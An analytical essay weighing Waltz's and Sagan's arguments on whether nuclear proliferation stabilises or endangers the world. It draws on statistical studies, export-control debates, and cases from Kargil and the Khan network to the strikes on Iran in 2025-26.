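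Waltz conceded that nuclear threats do not protect land whose ownership is in doubt: "Where territorial claims are shadowy and disputed, deterrent writs do not run." He also admitted that a weak state might one day use its bombs, but thought the damage would be local and the world "will not end". Later research undermines that second judgement. Xia and colleagues estimated in Nature Food in 2022 that smoke from a large nuclear war between India and Pakistan could ruin enough harvests to starve more than two billion people.

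### The argument applied to Iran

Thirty years later, Waltz (2012) applied the theory to Iran in *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*. He saw three ways the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme could end. Sanctions and diplomacy might persuade Iran to stop, which he thought unlikely. Iran might develop the ability to build a weapon without building one, but Israel would still feel threatened and would continue its sabotage and assassinations, which might convince Iran that it needed a weapon. Or Iran might build the bomb, which Waltz thought would probably be best because he blamed the region's instability on Israel's nuclear monopoly.

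Waltz answered the usual fears about an Iranian bomb. He argued that Iran's leaders wanted to survive, and had not closed the Strait of Hormuz despite threatening to. They would not give a bomb to terrorists they could not control, since investigators might trace the material. He thought Iran's neighbours would not rush to build their own, because they had not done so when Israel armed itself in the 1960s. Wohlstetter had mocked governments for fearing only the N+1 country, the next to get the bomb, but Waltz found the pattern reassuring because existing nuclear states had objected to each newcomer and then learned to live with it.

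In a public debate in 2007, printed as *A nuclear Iran* (Sagan, 2007), Waltz claimed it was "100 percent true" that nobody had ever attacked a nuclear state in a way that threatened its "manifestly vital interests". The claim depends on what counts as "vital". Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it already had the bomb, but they fought over land Israel had occupied six years earlier. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, seized part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Neither attack endangered the survival of the state attacked, so the claim holds if "vital interests" means survival, but then nuclear weapons offer much less protection than the claim suggests.

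The recent war in Iran has revived interest in Kenneth Waltz's work, according to *India, Kenneth Waltz and the Iran War*, a blog post from the Indian policy institute CSEP. A supporter of Waltz can point out that Iran, which had no bomb, was attacked, while North Korea, which has one, has not been. But Iran was attacked because of its nuclear programme, so its experience shows the danger of seeking a bomb as well as why a government might want one.

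### Sagan on the people who handle the weapons

Scott Sagan of Stanford University, Waltz's opponent in that debate, objected that "imperfect, normal human beings inside imperfect, normal organizations" manage nuclear weapons. He made his full case in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, which he and Waltz first published in 1995. Sagan thought Waltz had mistaken a description of what a sensible government would do for a prediction of what governments will do. Large organisations follow routines, protect their budgets and seldom fix a problem until something has gone wrong.

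According to Sagan, deterrence is stable only if nobody attacks a rival that is still building its bomb, each side's weapons can survive a surprise attack, and nobody sets off a weapon by accident or without orders. Much of his evidence comes from the United States, where civilians control a very professional military. He reasoned that problems found there would be worse elsewhere.

He found that senior American officers kept recommending preventive war after civilian leaders had ruled it out. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned that the country would soon be entrusting its survival to "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians", and he wanted it to be ready for general war before then. The next year President Eisenhower asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" In the 1960s the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it feasible to bomb China's nuclear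 sites, and in 1969 the Soviet military prepared for a similar strike.

Waltz thought officers were no keener than civilians to use force in a crisis. Sagan accepted that this might be true of military interventions in general, but not of preventive war. The documents he cites show officers pressing for preventive war, but in each case the political leaders refused. Such pressure is more worrying in a country such as Pakistan, where the army has ruled directly for more than half of the state's history.

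Sagan also doubted that armed forces would protect their weapons properly if left alone. US Navy leaders resisted missile-carrying submarines, now the safest part of the American arsenal, because they feared losing money for ordinary ships. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages through an undersea cable and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable, which gave the US Navy the patrol plans of the Soviet missile submarines.

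China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no nuclear force that could reliably survive an attack until the early 1980s. Sagan cited this delay to dispute Waltz's claim that such forces are easy to build. Yet nobody attacked China in those years, although the United States and the Soviet Union both considered it. The case supports Sagan on how armed forces behave and Waltz on how much uncertainty it takes to deter an enemy.

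### Near-accidents

Accidents are a harder problem for Waltz's argument, because threats of punishment deter only people who mean to attack. In his earlier book *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan combined a study of American nuclear operations with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where the parts interact in ways nobody fully understands and there is little time to correct a mistake. Sagan added that people inside such systems have reasons to hide errors.

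Several of his examples come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962:

- The Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of ten test missiles at a California base, then launched the tenth on a test that it had scheduled earlier. Nobody seems to have considered what Soviet intelligence might make of the launch.
- Officers in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own authority. Someone later altered the evidence to keep this from investigators.
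- On 28 October an operator loaded a training tape into a warning system, and air defence headquarters heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Controllers learned the truth only when nothing exploded.

A similar mistake happened in November 1979, when data from an exercise appeared on American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. "Too Close for Comfort" (2014), a report from the London policy institute Chatham House, lists that alarm among 13 episodes of near nuclear use since 1962. It found that individuals several times prevented disaster by using their own judgement, sometimes against the rules. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

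Hagerty (1996) observed that optimists find the same record reassuring because deterrence held despite all these mishaps. They have a point, since a leader who receives a doubtful warning has strong reason to wait, and the people involved did wait. But 13 episodes without nuclear war are too few to show that each was safe. Even if each had carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, the world would have had about an even chance of getting through all 13 without one.

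Waltz asked why new nuclear states should find it harder to control their weapons than the old ones did, since the old ones managed it when their weapons were crude and relations between them were at their worst. Sagan answered that India and Pakistan have less time to check a warning. American and Soviet leaders had hours in the age of bombers and about half an hour in the 1960s, but India and Pakistan share a border and had only minutes from the start. He added that secret programmes escape outside criticism and that poor states may build unsafe bombs. United Nations inspectors thought a rifle bullet could have set off the bomb Iraq was designing before 1991.

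Leaders who fear a sudden attack on their capital may also let junior commanders fire on their own. During the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorized officers in advance to launch chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. That January, American bombs blew up an ammunition store near Basra in an explosion so large that Soviet and Israeli officials asked Washington about it. An Iraqi officer could have mistaken the explosion for a nuclear attack and launched those weapons at Israel.

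A country that stores a few warheads apart from its missiles is less likely to have an accident than one with thousands ready to fire. Sagan came close to Waltz's view on this one advantage of small arsenals, and he wanted Russia and the United States to store their warheads separately too. But separated weapons take longer to use, so a government that fears a surprise attack has a reason to put them together.

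### Counting the pairs

The simplest argument against Waltz is that the number of pairs of states that could in principle fight a nuclear war grows faster than the number of nuclear states. There are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs among *n* states, so nine states make 36 pairs and twenty make 190, more than five times as many.

Suppose each pair has the same small chance *p* of nuclear war every year, and that what happens to one pair does not affect the others. With *N* pairs over *T* years,

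*chance of at least one nuclear war = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)*

Over fifty years this gives:

| Yearly chance for each pair | Nine states, 36 pairs | Twenty states, 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83% | over 99.9% |

All three rows are compatible with what has happened so far. Adding up the years during which each pair of the nine nuclear states has both been armed gives about 1,600 years, without a nuclear war. Even if the risk were 1 in 1,000 per pair per year, the chance of no nuclear war over that time would be about one in five.

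It is unrealistic to assume that every pair of nuclear states carries the same risk, since Britain and France are less likely to fight than India and Pakistan. A Japanese bomb would add nine pairs, but the dangerous ones would mainly be those with China, North Korea and perhaps Russia. If eight of today's 36 pairs are dangerous and each of eleven new nuclear states adds two more, the number of dangerous pairs would rise from eight to thirty, slightly less than fourfold.

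The risks of war between different pairs of nuclear states are also not independent. A war between two states can draw in their allies, and a crisis can leave every government more careful, as Nye said of the Cuban missile crisis. The risk of some accidents depends more on the number of arsenals than on the number of pairs, so going from nine nuclear states to twenty would only about double that risk.

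Waltz's theory raises a deeper problem with the sum, which treats a new arsenal purely as a danger. The only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so when nobody else had them. If Iran built a bomb, Iran and Israel would become a new nuclear-armed pair, but Israel would also have more reason never to use its own weapons. The table leaves out that benefit, along with any conventional wars the new bomb might prevent. It shows how quickly small risks add up if they exist, but doesn't measure their size.

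### What the statistical studies found

Political scientists have tried to measure the effect from past conflicts. In a 2009 study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Robert Rauchhaus examined pairs of states year by year from 1885 to 2000. He used a form of logistic regression to estimate how nuclear weapons changed the odds of conflict, allowing for other influences such as distance and alliances. War was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but such pairs took more risks in minor disputes. When only one state had them, both disputes and wars were more likely.

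This pattern is called the stability-instability paradox. If two states are sure that neither will dare start a big war, each may feel freer to start a small fight.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the result in the same journal in 2015. They pointed out that the earlier estimate made nuclear pairs about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, which is hard to believe. Estimates this extreme tend to appear when an outcome is very rare in one group. If nuclear pairs fought no wars in the data, ordinary logistic regression would have no finite answer, because a more extreme estimate would always fit a little better. Using methods they considered more suitable, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and other pairs in how often they fought wars or smaller clashes. They did find more low-level conflict when only one side had the bomb, apparently because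 states widened their ambitions after acquiring it.

States that expect trouble are the most likely to build nuclear weapons, so a simple comparison will make the weapons appear to cause quarrels that came before them. In 2009, Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo addressed this problem by first modelling which states would build nuclear weapons, then using the model to separate the effect of the weapons from that of the quarrels. They found that nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic standing but made little difference to whether it fought. The method works only if something affects the decision to build a bomb without also affecting the risk of war in some other way, and it is hard to be sure of that.

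Of these studies, only Rauchhaus's shows the large reduction in war that Waltz expected, and its figure is too large to trust. Bell and Miller found no effect, but there may still be one. Few pairs of nuclear states have serious quarrels, so a study could easily miss a real benefit.

In *Iran and the Bomb* (Kahl and Waltz 2012), Colin Kahl thought a nuclear Iran could probably be deterred from deliberately using a bomb, but he accused Waltz of ignoring research showing that new nuclear states are often more reckless. Waltz was willing to accept more low-level conflict to avoid large wars. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the small conflicts are to escalate.

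### Kargil and May 2025

India and Pakistan are the best test of this. In the spring of 1999, about a year after both countries' nuclear tests, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir and held mountain positions near Kargil. India took about two months to drive them out. By most counts more than a thousand people died, the usual threshold for scholars to call a conflict a war. Waltz wrote in 2012 that two nuclear states had never fought a "full-scale" war, a claim that would be false without the adjective. In *Sagan Responds*, part of their exchange in The National Interest, Sagan said that Waltz exaggerated how much peace the bomb brings.

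India's conduct supports Waltz. When Pakistan sent fighters into Kashmir in 1965, the Indian army responded by invading Pakistan and advancing towards Lahore. In 1999 the Indian government kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control, although this made the fighting harder. *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* argues that nuclear weapons were critical in keeping this crisis, and another in 2001–02, from becoming full-scale war. Kashmir is also the sort of disputed territory that Waltz thought a bomb would not protect.

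Pakistan's conduct fits Sagan's argument better. A small group of generals planned the operation, and people still dispute how much the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, knew. The planners may have counted on the bomb to limit India's response. Pakistan had taken a similar gamble in 1965 without nuclear weapons, but the bomb probably made this one look safer.

India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role, and on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir that it called terrorist camps. The fighting, with aircraft, missiles and drones, lasted four days. India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one close to the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi, and Pakistan attacked bases in India. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

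Waltz died in 2013, but he had given his answer the year before. When Keck (2012) asked him in *Kenneth Waltz on “Why Iran Should Get the Bomb”* about attacks in India by groups based in Pakistan, he replied that nuclear states can still have deadly skirmishes, but that none had ever grown into full-scale war. That remained true in 2025, when neither army invaded and both governments stopped fighting within days.

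India has become more willing to strike Pakistan. It did not cross the Line of Control in 1999, but it bombed one site inside Pakistan in 2019 and hit major air bases in 2025. Each time, Indian leaders learned that they could go further without a nuclear reply, and nobody outside Pakistan's command knows where the limit is. Pakistani officers might also mistake an attack on an air base for an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces, and they would have only minutes to decide. The 2025 crisis ended as Waltz predicted such fights would, but it also created the conditions in which Sagan expected a fatal error.

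### Why the rate stays unknown

The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. That is true of the danger, but it does not show which of them is right, and Sagan could be wrong for a century without anyone being able to prove it.

The record is far too short to settle the matter, as a rough calculation shows. India and Pakistan fought three wars between independence in 1947 and India's first nuclear test in 1974, or about one every nine years. Suppose, generously to Waltz, that the bomb now prevents all such wars, and that a nuclear war would kill a hundred times as many people as one of them. The bomb then saves lives on average only if they fight a nuclear war less than once in 900 years. Both countries have been openly armed for 28 years, and it would take about 2,700 years without a nuclear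 war to be 95% confident, on that evidence alone, that the rate is so low.

The argument therefore has to depend on evidence about how decisions are made, some of which could appear much sooner. Waltz's case would be stronger if records from several crises showed that leaders held back because they feared even a small arsenal, and that their officers kept the weapons locked up and followed orders. It would also be stronger if a study with enough cases to detect a difference found that rivals that both got the bomb later fought less than similar rivals that did not both get it.

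Sagan's case would be stronger with proof that a new nuclear state had moved or armed its weapons without its leaders' knowledge, or that a false alarm had nearly led to a launch and only luck had stopped it. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion would be stronger evidence than any document. Most of what is known about near-accidents comes from the United States, which has opened many of its files. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have released very little, so the small number of known near-accidents in those countries is poor evidence that they have had few.

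## Whether controls on materials keep determined states out

Governments have spent more than fifty years trying to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, largely by controlling uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them. People who think this has worked usually point out that there are nine nuclear states today, far fewer than the 25 that Kennedy feared in 1963.

### Nine states instead of twenty-five

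Frank von Hippel and Seyed Hossein Mousavian, in the article that nuclear-news reposted, offer a firmer starting point than the figure of twenty-five, which did not measure what would have happened without controls. In 1995, negotiators of the test-ban treaty listed 44 states that they judged technically capable of building a bomb, yet by the article's count only four have built one outside the NPT or after leaving it. The list was generous, since a research reactor was enough to qualify, and it included Bangladesh. The count of four includes Israel, which was armed before the NPT took effect, and leaves out South Africa. Correcting both still gives four states that have built a first bomb since 1970.

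Few states have nuclear weapons. This could be because controls on materials work, because few governments wanted a bomb, or because allies talked most of those that did out of it. Export controls hardly explain why Ireland has no nuclear weapons, and Sweden, which also has none, had the industry to make its own material. To separate these explanations, researchers have to compare states that differ in access to material but are otherwise alike.

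### What foreign help does

If access to material matters, states with a foreign supplier should get the bomb more often than states without one. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, tested this on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted three kinds of help as sensitive: help designing or building a weapon, a significant supply of weapon-grade material, and help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Ordinary reactors, scientific exchanges and uranium mining did not count. He estimated how sensitive help changed a country's chance of getting the bomb in a given year, allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government.

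Sensitive help multiplied that chance by about eight. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, the multiple was a little over four. This figure is more useful because all of these governments had shown some interest in a bomb. When Kroenig compared recipients only with similar countries that had received no help, the multiple rose above thirteen.

These are large effects estimated from very few events. Nine countries got the bomb in those years, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had sensitive help. Kroenig's standard errors imply that the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28, and for countries with programmes from barely above 1 to 17. His list of recipients is worth reading alongside what they did later:

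| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Bomb, 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Bomb, by 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | No bomb |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Bomb, by about 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | No bomb |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | No bomb |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | No bomb |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | No bomb |
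| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | No known bomb |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | No bomb |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | No bomb |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Bomb, 2006 |

Two-thirds of the countries that received this kind of help never built a bomb, and six of the nine that got one by 2000 did so without it. Kroenig's classification of recipients is also debatable. His text presents Egypt as a country that failed because suppliers kept turning it down, but his own list includes it as a recipient of French help from 1980.

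Another difficulty is that suppliers do not supply reprocessing plants at random. France helped Israel knowing roughly what Israel wanted, and a government determined to build a bomb will look harder for a supplier. Matching countries by wealth and rivalry does not remove this problem, because nobody can observe how badly a government wants the bomb.

Kroenig's largest effect was for industrial capacity, which export rules cannot withhold. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons as a similar country below that threshold. His results support the idea that capacity matters, but also suggest that controls become less effective as countries industrialise.

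In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that even training scientists or supplying research reactors made recipients more likely to seek the bomb and to get it. He considered no nuclear assistance "proliferation-proof", and thought the danger was greatest when a country that had received such help later faced a military threat.

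Kroenig had left this sort of help out of his measure of sensitive aid, and he and three other critics replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). If only enrichment, reprocessing and weapons help matter, suppliers can go on selling ordinary reactors. But if Fuhrmann is right, Article IV of the NPT, which promises civilian technology to members, works against the rest of the treaty.

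Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar problem in the IAEA's aid programme. Their 2014 study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution looked at the agency's technical cooperation projects, which range from crop research to uranium processing. States that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The agency that inspects nuclear plants may therefore have encouraged some governments to want a bomb, though governments that already wanted one also had reason to apply for the help.

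Nicholas Miller disagrees about the danger of civilian power. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, he argues that a power programme gives a state more technical skill but also attracts outside attention and makes the state more vulnerable to sanctions, because its reactors depend on foreign fuel and parts. He found no significant evidence that countries with power programmes were more likely to get the bomb. His finding seems the better guide to ordinary power stations today, because Fuhrmann's data include the 1950s and 1960s. Suppliers asked for much less in return then, as Canada did with the reactor that India used for its first bomb.

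### What joining the treaty does

Measuring the effect of the treaty itself is harder still. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes three groups of members that look the same in the data. Some governments had no interest in a bomb, so the treaty changed nothing for them. Others wanted one but joined under pressure and then found themselves bound by it. A third group joined under one leader and regretted it under the next. Every government has a reason to claim it belongs to the first group. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

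In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the effect of joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from the traits that made countries likely to join. They estimated each country's likelihood of joining in each year, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. By their estimate, a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14% for a member. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, and an unmeasured influence would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

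But secret ambition could have a large influence that nobody has measured. Today's data can't help much either, because all but five of the world's states are now members of the treaty (Gibbons 2021, *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*), which leaves almost no others to compare them with. The treaty probably reduced the number of weapons programmes, but nobody knows whether it did so sixfold.

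The non-proliferation system may also have made some programmes harder to stop. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research project at George Washington University, examined states' moves both towards nuclear weapons and away from them. It found that the system discouraged states from starting programmes, but that states that already had them became less likely to give them up. One plausible reason is that only the most determined governments start a programme when the penalties are high.

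### Kemp and Hymans on who can build a plant

Export controls work only if suppliers have something to withhold, and Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this is no longer true of the most important technology, the gas centrifuge. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the two isotopes of uranium by weight. The basic model dates from the 1960s, and Kemp thinks nearly all states could now make it without foreign help or export-controlled parts. A centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect from outside.

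By 1960, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, American experts worried that West Germany's open research on gas centrifuges would spread the technology, perhaps to China. They recommended secrecy but knew it would protect only the latest improvements, so they also wanted safeguards on exported centrifuges and controls on the uranium trade.

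Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the technical barrier to building centrifuges slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary machine tools became good enough to make them. He found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with few people and modest resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kroenig describes the engineering as harder, with cylinders that spin at about 300 metres a second and often fly out of control and crash when the engineers are inexperienced.

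Kemp gives good evidence that many states could build centrifuges, but whether they could go from there to a bomb is less certain. Pakistan is the only country whose first bombs used uranium from centrifuges, and it began with designs taken from Europe. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and stopped. So no state has yet followed the whole unaided route that Kemp describes. This might be because controls elsewhere still get in the way, or because the states that could do it do not want to. Kemp favours the second explanation. He would keep export controls because they slow the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to the bomb, but he wants governments to put more effort into addressing the security fears and desire for status that make leaders want a bomb.

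Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, argues that the barrier to building a bomb lies within the state itself. In his 2012 Foreign Affairs article "Botching the Bomb", he wrote that all seven countries that launched weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. Since the technology had become easier, Hymans blamed management. He argued that in dictatorships with weak institutions, rulers bully their scientists, reward loyalty and set impossible deadlines, and the scientists learn to hide problems.

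Export controls and inspections could explain his numbers just as well, since both tightened sharply in the 1970s, at about the time the success rate he reports drops. Poor management and tighter controls probably work together, because a badly run programme suffers most when it has to make difficult parts itself. Kemp concedes the same about Libya and possibly Iraq.

### The three customers of A. Q. Khan

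The customers of one supplier, Abdul Qadeer Khan, allow a rough test of these arguments. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to the enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs home and built Pakistan's enrichment programme around them, buying parts from European firms that often knew or guessed what the parts were for. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how the technology then spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

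Kroenig dates these sales from 1987 to 2002 and rejects the view that Khan was a rogue scientist. In a Wilson Center talk summarised by Litwak, he argued that senior Pakistani officials went along with the sales, hoping that a few hostile nuclear states would constrain American power. Other analysts put more weight on greed, and Pakistan's government has always denied responsibility.

Libya bought almost everything for its programme, including a weapon design, but made almost no progress. Many of its centrifuge parts were still in boxes when it gave up the programme in December 2003, two months after American and European officials had intercepted a ship carrying more of them. Iran used what it bought to learn how to build its own centrifuges. North Korea also bought enrichment technology, but its first bomb used plutonium from a reactor it had built itself. Export controls could not have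 stopped it from building that reactor, which was based on a 1950s design that Britain had published.

Khan's network shows how hard it is to police sales of parts, since its suppliers used small workshops in several countries and shipped through Dubai. But it also shows, as Hymans argues, that buying a plant does not give a government the organisation to run one. Intelligence services, rather than inspectors, broke up the trade.

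### South Korea and Taiwan

American pressure worked best on governments that needed American protection. In 1971 President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea, and its president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret weapons programme. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States warned him that the purchase would put the whole relationship at risk, including finance for a power reactor, and he cancelled it in January 1976.

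Taiwan began work on nuclear weapons after China's 1964 test, and had a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium. It was a member of the NPT and accepted inspections. In 1976 it promised Washington that it would give up reprocessing, but quietly carried on. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist who had been informing the CIA for years, left for the United States, and American officials then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

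Both states had the engineers to complete a weapons programme, but they could not replace the American guarantee or, in Taiwan's case, American arms and goodwill. Kroenig's figures are consistent with this: a country in a defence pact with a nuclear power had roughly a sixth of the risk of one without, although the estimate is imprecise. Controls on materials helped here by causing delay. A reprocessing plant takes years to order and build, which gave Washington time to notice the project and get it cancelled.

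This kind of pressure depends on the ally believing that it will keep its protection. It is no use against an enemy.

### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told the inspectors that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams. Their samples suggested that it had done so several times and had not declared all the plutonium. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

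North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before the three-month notice period ended. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium plants until the end of 2002, when the deal collapsed after American officials accused it of running a secret enrichment programme. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal, and claimed that it needed to give only one day's notice because it had already served the rest. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

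CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* observes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is true, but North Korea had made the plutonium for its first bombs mainly in plants that inspectors had visited. The inspectors did their work well, and governments had ten years' warning before North Korea withdrew from the treaty and nearly four more years before it tested a bomb. Those governments could not agree on how to stop it. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, which made a military strike very dangerous.

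### Iraq, and whether bombing a reactor helps

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards. Israeli leaders said they had stopped Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb, and many people have accepted this because Iraq never got one.

The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, however, drew on Iraqi sources to argue in International Security in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb before the strike, but had no dedicated programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and inspectors would have been watching. After the strike, Saddam ordered a secret programme to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who later defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and the investment from $400 million to $10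 billion. Hamza exaggerated about other things, so these figures may be too high, but other Iraqi scientists also describe a large expansion.

The new route was slower. According to Kroenig, between 1981 and 1991 Iraq tried and failed to master centrifuges, chemical enrichment and lasers, among other methods, before it settled on electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. Throughout this period, IAEA inspectors visited declared buildings at Iraq's main nuclear centre and found nothing wrong. The programme ended only when Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

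The strike on Osirak increased Iraq's effort but made it take a harder path. Which effect mattered more depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor intact. Braut-Hegghammer has the better evidence on this, because diverting plutonium from an inspected French reactor would have been difficult to hide for long. A secret programme with ten times the staff was a greater danger, and it might well have produced a bomb in the 1990s if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait.

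Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in September 2007 is better evidence that strikes work. Syria had built the reactor in secret and, as far as anyone knows, did not try again. But Syria was poorer than Iraq and had a civil war from 2011.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) reports that states attack nuclear programmes mainly when they expect the owner to use the bomb or become more aggressive, and that fear of retaliation or condemnation does little to deter them. A good number of the programmes in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were under IAEA safeguards when attacked. This is awkward for the treaty, because a government that opens its plants to inspectors also reveals their locations to its enemies.

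### Iran at the threshold

Iran came close to a bomb while under international inspection. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had run a weapons programme before 2003, and American officials have long assessed that the programme stopped that year. Iran kept its enrichment plants, which it said were for peaceful purposes.

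In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on parts of its programme, for fifteen years or longer, in return for relief from sanctions. It could not enrich uranium above 3.67% uranium-235 or keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium compound. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored the sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran started to exceed them the next year, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60%.

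The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Less than a tenth of the enrichment work needed for a bomb remained.

In 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's nuclear agency, compared Iran's position to having made an engine and a gearbox without assembling the car. Levite and Dalton quote him to show how a state at the nuclear threshold describes itself. Such a state gets some of the caution that a bomb would inspire in its enemies, without all the drawbacks of building one. According to the study from the Rising Powers Initiative, being close to a bomb makes a state more likely to build one but also more likely to stop, since it can always start again.

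Outsiders cannot tell where the state means to stop. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Iran a threshold state because it had uranium enriched to 60%, and Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, pointed out that no other country without nuclear weapons was enriching to that level. Such a state is in what Nye called the "valley of vulnerability".

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

The IAEA board's finding against Iran on 12 June 2025 was mainly about work done before 2003, a matter the agency had declared closed in 2015, as von Hippel and Mousavian note. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day. The United States also attacked, using its heaviest conventional bombs. Twelve days of attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA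 increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored the United Nations sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. Talks between Iran and the United States resumed in 2026. On 27 February Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said Iran was willing to stop making highly enriched uranium and to dilute its stock. Israel attacked the next day and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of its military command, and American forces again joined the bombing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites were among the targets.

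The Security Council condemned Israel for bombing Osirak in 1981. By April 2026 it had not condemned the attacks on Iran, although it had condemned Iran for hitting its Gulf neighbours and closing the Strait of Hormuz.

Inspectors have not returned to any of Iran's bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can no longer say how much uranium enriched to 60% Iran has, what form it is in or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency also does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains any uranium. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network that was bombed. Iran has not handed over the plant's design either, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

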